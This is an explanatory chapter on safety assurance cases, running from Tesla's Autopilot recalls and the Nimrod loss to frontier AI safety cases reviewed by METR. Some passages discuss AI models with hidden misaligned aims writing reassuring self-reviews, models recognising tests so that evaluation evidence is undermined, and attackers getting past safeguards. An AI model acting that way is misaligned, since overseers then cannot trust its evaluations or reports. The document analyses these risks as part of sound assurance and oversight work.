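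Tesla has come closest to releasing a car's driving software as a minimum viable product (MVP). It gives customers driver-assistance software that is still under development, requires them to supervise it and sends updates over the internet. In October 2021, one update caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla withdrew it within a day, soon released a corrected version and formally recalled nearly 12,000 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes from the fault. The assumptions behind failing fast held here because the fault appeared often, did little harm and was fixed by the next update.

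The response to inattentive drivers was much slower. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both cars were Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive. The following April, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said that foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because crashes had continued.

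The failure appeared early, but the recall came more than seven years after the Williston crash. A software update can fix a false alarm overnight, but it cannot reliably make a bored driver watch the road. Consent was also a problem, because only the Tesla owners had chosen to use the software, not the pedestrians and other drivers around them.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. Such behaviour is a warning even when nobody gets hurt, and a developer following Koopman and Wagner's approach would treat each report as a near miss.

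Tesla introduced its taxi service more gradually, starting in Austin in June 2025 with a small fleet, a limited area and an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026, it began to carry some passengers without an employee in the car. These steps resemble staged testing, which also needs evidence that other people can examine. Tesla reported the service's first crashes to NHTSA but withheld the descriptions of what had happened as confidential, so outsiders could count the crashes without being able to tell whether a given crash was a reason to stop.

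### Iterate inside a stage, not across a gate

A company can get much of the benefit of failing fast in places where failure does no harm. Before it buys any driverless vehicles, the factory could have human drivers follow the route software's instructions for two weeks. If parts still arrive late because the lifts are slow, the company will have learned from two weeks' work that driverless vehicles will not help. This experiment is an MVP in Ries's sense because it tests whether the product is worth having, though not whether the AI is safe.

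Engineers can then change the network as often as they like while it runs on recordings, in simulation or in the empty hall. With 100 runs at dummies each night, they can try a new version every evening and see its mistakes by morning. They can also adopt IMVU's rule that after a failure, nobody makes another change until someone has found the cause.

When the engineers think the network is ready, they have to stop changing it. The silent trial collects 200 encounters a day, so if they installed a new version every five days, each version would have only 1,000 encounters. Even if it missed no one, the 3/*n* rule would show only that it misses fewer than 1 person in 333, and the requirement is 1 in 5,000. The dispatcher's screen can keep changing every week, provided someone has shown that it cannot affect how the vehicles move.

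Whoever decides whether a system can leave a test stage must not depend on it passing. *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem (2022)* calls the question of who may approve driverless use of public roads the most important ethical issue in the field. It asks readers to imagine running a company that must give a driverless public demonstration but has no safety case. Someone in that position will find it easy to believe that a clever team and many test miles are enough.

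### A decision test for three uses

A team can release a system early if it can answer yes to all four questions in the table. If any answer is no, the team has to change the conditions of use or learn from failures in a safer setting.

| Question | Maintenance-report summariser | Factory vehicle | Reactor protection function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will early use teach the team something that a safer test cannot? | Yes, which details planners need | Yes, how people behave around the vehicles | Hardly anything |
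| Can someone undo the harm? | Yes, while planners still read the original reports | No, if it is a serious injury | No |
| Will someone notice a failure in time to stop it? | Bad wording, yes; a missing warning, perhaps not | Only if the scanner stops the vehicle | No |
| Have the people at risk accepted it? | Yes | Some workers may have, visitors have not | No |
| Decision | Release early after a short test, and keep the originals in use | Iterate without people, then pass the gates | Iterate offline, then fix the design for assessment |

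The summariser condenses technicians' notes for the people who plan maintenance. If it handles 400 reports a month, four of which contain a warning that needs action, and it leaves out 1 warning in 20, it will miss about one warning every five months. Planners will complain about clumsy wording on the first day, but they may never notice a missing warning. Before release, the team should run the program on 100 old reports with known warnings. If every warning appears in the summaries, the program probably leaves out fewer than 3% of warnings like these. The team can then release it to a few planners who still read the original reports for any equipment that protects people. If those planners stop reading the originals, some of the answers in the table change to no, and the summariser needs a full assurance case.

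For the factory vehicle, the decision depends on the scanner. Suppose engineers have already shown, with 3,000 runs at dummies, that it fails for at most 1 in 1,000 of the people the network misses. If one vehicle then met 400 people with a network that missed 1 person in 100, the expected number of serious injuries would be:

400 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.0004

That is 40% of the factory's allowance for a year. A factory in a hurry could make a reasonable case for starting one slow vehicle, with a rider at the brake, before the silent trial ends, but not for starting ten, which would cause an average of 0.05 serious injuries in a year, 50 times the allowance. Even the single vehicle should wait if there is no evidence for the scanner.

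The reactor's protection system has to act about once a year, and it may fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 of these demands. If the operator installed an early version that failed on 1 demand in 100, the plant would run for a century on average before the first failure. The operator would learn almost nothing from decades of success, and the first failure could release radioactive material. Engineers can still try as many designs as they like on simulated demands. Once they choose one, independent assessors need about 30,000 fresh, representative demands without a failure to support the 1 in 10,000 figure. Any later change to the program could require another 30,000. A separate program that only advises when to inspect the protection system's relays could start much as the summariser does, as long as the plant keeps its existing schedule of tests.

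## Review an assurance case

By the time the factory wants ten vehicles to drive themselves, the team has spent more than nine months on the argument and its tests, but an outside reviewer may have only a week. The reviewer can't repeat the tests in that time, so they have to look for flaws that would make the argument fail, starting with any that would make further checks pointless. For example, they would check that a trial took place where the vehicles will work before checking its statistics.

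### Six questions, in order

The reviewer first compares the top claim with the actual use. This means visiting the site to check the speeds, routes, hours, users and software version, because people often run a system differently from how its designers described it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. Any test results for the filters therefore did not apply to those conversations.

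The reviewer should next check for missing hazards by writing a list before opening the team's, because people who read an existing list first tend to think of the same things. Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed, using the method biologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose the team lists 15 hazards, the reviewer lists 12, and 9 appear on both. The reviewer has found 60% of the team's hazards. If the reviewer also found about 60% of all the hazards that exist, there are 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The two lists contain 18 different hazards, so about two are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are hard for anyone to think of.

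For each piece of evidence, the reviewer asks how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. The reviewer also checks whether success rates are measured per attempt or per attacker. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts could still get past AI models' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, about 7% of single attempts would succeed. A developer could then truthfully report that its safeguard stops 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who kept trying would soon get through.

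The fourth question is which assumptions could change the result most. The factory's calculation multiplies four figures, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the injury rate tenfold. The most important assumptions are therefore the ones behind the figures that could be furthest out. The number of encounters comes from counts on the site and might be out by a factor of two. The share of unstopped encounters that end in serious injury is 1 in 10, which could be too low by a factor of ten at most. The scanner's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could be too low by a factor of 1,000 for people lying below its beam. The scanner therefore deserves more of the reviewer's week than its share of the pages would suggest.

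The reviewer then asks the team what result would prove the case wrong and who is looking for it. An adequate answer is specific, such as "four missed people in one month" rather than "We would stop if the vehicles turned out to be unsafe." If the team can't name a specific result, its claim is probably too vague to test.

Last, the reviewer checks who gains from approval. This check includes the reviewer, who may lose the next contract by rejecting the case. A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, so the check is most useful once the reviewer knows which steps rest on somebody's judgement. If the person who decided that late detections were harmless also gets a bonus for launching on time, someone else should reassess whether they are harmless.

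### Four faults in a weak case

Suppose the factory had been in a hurry and had written this case instead.

| Part of the case | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicles are safe for people anywhere on the site |
| Hazards | A vehicle hits someone who is standing or walking, or drops its load on someone |
| Evidence | The network found the person in 99.9% of 20,000 test images. One vehicle with a rider met 600 people in the indoor aisles by day and hit nobody |
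| Fallback | The scanner has a certificate for performance level *d*, so it fails for at most 1 in 1,000 of the people the network misses |
| Withdrawal | The vehicles stop if the scanner has to stop them four times in a month for people the network missed |
| Approval | The site's safety manager, who does not report to the head of production |

The claim covers more than the trial did. "Anywhere on the site" includes the outdoor yard and the night shift, and the vehicle has not operated in either. The team can quickly correct this by limiting the claim to the indoor aisles by day.

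The list of hazards leaves out people lying on the floor. There are about five a year, and they face the worst injuries. The withdrawal rule would not reveal the problem if the scanner's beam passes above them.

The evidence does not support the claim. The 99.9% is a share of images, not of encounters. The trial did cover 600 encounters, but the team counted collisions instead of misses. If the network had missed 1 person in 100, it would have missed about six, but the rider or the scanner would probably have stopped the vehicle each time, so the trial would still have ended without a collision.

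The fourth fault is the scanner figure of 1 in 1,000, which everything else depends on. The certificate covers only faults inside the device, so the team has no evidence for the figure until it makes the 3,000 runs at dummies.

The reviewer finds nothing seriously wrong on the last two questions. The team has named a result that would stop the vehicles, and the safety manager has no delivery date to meet. A reviewer who scored each part might therefore pass this case, though any one of the four faults is enough to send it back.

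### What went wrong with the Nimrod

The safety case for the Nimrod, the Royal Air Force patrol aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, had a weakness that a checklist alone would not fix. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and so treated the case as paperwork.

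BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up most of the case between 2001 and 2005. It left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and according to the review, it did not tell its customer how much work was unfinished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the case without reading BAE's reports. In the accident, fuel probably escaped around the time of air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have exposed this danger and prevented the loss.

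Thirty years of flying is evidence, but only about faults common enough to have caused an accident in that time. Much of that flying also took place before engineers added air-to-air refuelling in 1982, so it could not show that refuelling was safe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for risks. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. They add that some writers on AI now recommend a risk case alongside the safety case, although the original idea was to replace the safety case.

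### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the Nimrod's problem comes from the method itself. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, she argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence for what one already thinks. She recommends that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis traditionally does.

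A 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how the bias works. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up in twos" and tried 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so only a set that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 3, could have shown them the mistake. A team that tests its vehicle only in situations it expects the vehicle to handle can miss mistakes in the same way.

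Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that engineers can be biased without one. Boeing certified the 737 MAX under detailed rules, and its engineers still assumed that pilots would catch a failure of MCAS. An explicit argument at least gives critics something to attack. But this shows only that safety cases may be no worse than the alternative, and Leveson's objection still applies to any case written without looking for evidence against it.

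One usual remedy is to record defeaters within the argument, as Assurance 2.0 requires. This helps, but authors may choose defeaters they can easily answer. Another is independent review, which depends on the reviewer having the time, knowledge and freedom to object. QinetiQ, for example, was nominally independent but didn't read the reports.

The third remedy is a written counter-case, in which someone outside the team argues as strongly as possible that the system will hurt people. For the factory, the writer might start with a night-shift worker who collapses in front of a loaded vehicle, then trace the event through the network, the scanner and the brakes. The team has to answer in writing, and whoever approves the vehicles reads both documents. Appointing someone to argue against the system may not be enough. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that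 sincere dissenters stimulated better thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. The factory should therefore choose someone who already has doubts, and reward them for finding faults.

### Do assurance cases improve safety?

Nobody has shown directly that assurance cases work. Leveson complained that most papers on safety cases give opinions or explain how to write one, without data on whether safety cases are effective. A 2017 NASA-funded report by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill drew on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It identified seven claimed benefits and gave evidence for and against each. Such a review can show why practitioners value assurance cases, but not whether accidents became rarer because of them.

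Accident records are hard to interpret. Reported oil and gas leaks on British offshore platforms fell in the decades after safety cases became compulsory. But a new regulator took over at about the same time, other rules changed, and people in the industry remembered the Piper Alpha disaster. Any of these could have reduced the leaks.

An experiment to test whether safety cases reduce major accidents would need a very large number of sites. Suppose plants without safety cases have one major accident in 1,000 years, and safety cases halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 45 accidents in the group without safety cases and 23 in the group with them. That would take 45,000 plant-years in each group, or 90 years with 500 plants in each.

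Researchers can more easily check the quality of the arguments. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues checked three real safety arguments, two about air traffic and one about storing nuclear waste, and found several kinds of faulty reasoning. This is evidence that experts make mistakes when they write safety cases. It is also weak evidence for the method, since having the reasoning written down allowed the critics to find the mistakes. A useful next experiment would be to give reviewers a case with planted faults and count how many they find with and without the six questions.

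The direct evidence is therefore thin, and a company shouldn't claim its product is safer merely because it has an assurance case. The value of the case depends on how strong its evidence is and how thoroughly critics have examined it.

### Putting a number on confidence

Tests can measure a system's failure rate, but confidence that the list of hazards is complete is a judgement about the argument. Many researchers have proposed ways to score confidence in each claim in a case and combine the scores into one figure for the top claim.

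It is hard to combine a reviewer's confidence in each claim into confidence in the whole case. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If all the doubts come from a single source, such as one unreliable log, the chance is 95%. If at most one of the claims can be false, the chance is zero. The same 20 scores can therefore lead to any answer from 0% to 95%, and usually nobody knows enough about how the doubts are related to choose one.

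In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance cases. They found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice, since the inventors had mostly just shown that their method gave a plausible answer in one example. Graydon and Holloway then constructed examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers. They recommended validating the techniques further before anyone relies on the resulting figures to approve a critical system.

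The best argument for putting a number on confidence is that people who approve systems act on a level of confidence anyway, and a number makes it visible. The calculations for expanding a fleet also need a prior confidence as an input. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the paper on residual doubt, reports that numerical estimates are difficult to make but that the effort of making them can improve the case. Improving the case seems the most sensible use of these estimates. If one reviewer is 95% confident that the scanner is independent of the camera and another is only 60% confident, the gap, which an average of 78% would hide, shows where the factory needs another test.

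### Language models as authors and critics

The same paper proposes producing confidence estimates with the Delphi method, using language models in place of human experts. In this method, several experts estimate a figure separately, read one another's reasons and then estimate again. Using language models makes the process cheap and easy to repeat, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people from different fields.

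Language models can also draft a whole case in minutes, which is useful for routine parts such as a table linking each requirement to its tests. But a model's draft can be fluent even where the reasoning is missing. When human authors have no good answer, the paragraph is often awkward or absent, and reviewers learn to look there for gaps. A team that lets a model write the argument may also skip the thinking that writing it was meant to require. Someone on the team should be able to defend each step without the document.

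Using a model to look for flaws in a case is safer, because the team loses only the time it takes to dismiss a bad objection. If a model raises 60 possible defeaters and each takes ten minutes to consider, the team spends ten hours, much less than it would take to repeat a 75-day trial. Usman Gohar and colleagues tried this in 2024 on the cases for two systems, and their models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. Today's models are much stronger. The factory can test its own model by planting ten faults in a copy of the case and counting how many the model finds. But the team should not treat a short list of objections as evidence that few exist.

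Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models and includes its model Claude's review of that assessment. Such a review may well catch errors of logic or arithmetic. But it can't provide much assurance on the main question, whether Anthropic's models have harmful aims that nobody has noticed, because a model with such aims might write a reassuring review.

### AI developers put the method to the test

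Two years ago, safety cases for the most capable AI models were mainly a proposal. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggested using them for both companies' own decisions and government regulation. Companies have now begun to write documents of this kind, and outsiders have begun to review them.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue training any frontier model this way. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors will be hard.

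According to 卜's Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's procedure includes several of the remedies for bias. The documentation must cover training, containment of the model and live monitoring. A colleague from outside the team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. The senior reviewers include the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case.

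As written, this is a strong answer to the fifth question, what would prove the case wrong. It answers the sixth less well, because everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model, whereas a nuclear operator needs permission from a regulator. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so there is no record yet of a dissent report stopping anything.

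Anthropic's report gives outsiders more to examine. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects it in most situations and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It claims only that the experience of adversarial training and the examination of how it trained the current models make such misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

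Four moderate reasons to think a model is aligned can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds, and each reason divides the odds of misalignment by three. Four independent reasons bring the odds down to 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1%. If all four repeat the same information, the odds are only 1 to 3, or 25%. A model that recognises tests could undermine the evidence from both its own tests and those of earlier models. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

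METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

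If a tow vehicle is safe mainly because it is slow, its safety case no longer holds once someone raises its speed. In the same way, a safety case that depends on a model's limited capability may not cover the next model. The assumption of limited capability may not hold for long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

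A reviewer should judge the conclusion and the argument separately, as METR did, because a poor argument that reaches a true conclusion this time may lead to a false one next time. METR had been blunter about the argument in an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, which put the risk from automated research at very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

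For METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions. METR saw far more for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. 春夏冬 (2026) writes in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff have had almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

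*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit a company, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. The unfavourable reviews are some evidence that METR is willing to criticise the companies it reviews. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

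*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, would rather have outside investigators produce and publish evidence. Other scientists could then judge both the risk and the evaluators for themselves, which would reduce the need to trust METR's independence. But precise claims and published evidence complement each other, because a company that hasn't written down its claim in advance can decide afterwards which results matter.

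Feakins and colleagues, writing before the reports of August and September, were more critical of the whole approach. They found that AI safety cases borrow the name of an established method but leave out much of its practice. In one published example, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument to connect them. Some authors count only harms above thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves it unclear when a known fault below that level becomes a hazard. Feakins and colleagues also object to relying on tests at release. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not just because test aircraft do not crash.

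The newer documents address part of this criticism. OpenAI wants the argument made before training continues, and Anthropic's argument covers how it trained its models as well as how they behave. But Feakins and colleagues also ask for a log that tracks every hazard to a decision, an attempt to remove each hazard before adding safeguards against it, and a named person who accepts the remaining risk. A reviewer can ask an AI developer for all three without waiting for a better theory of how the models work.
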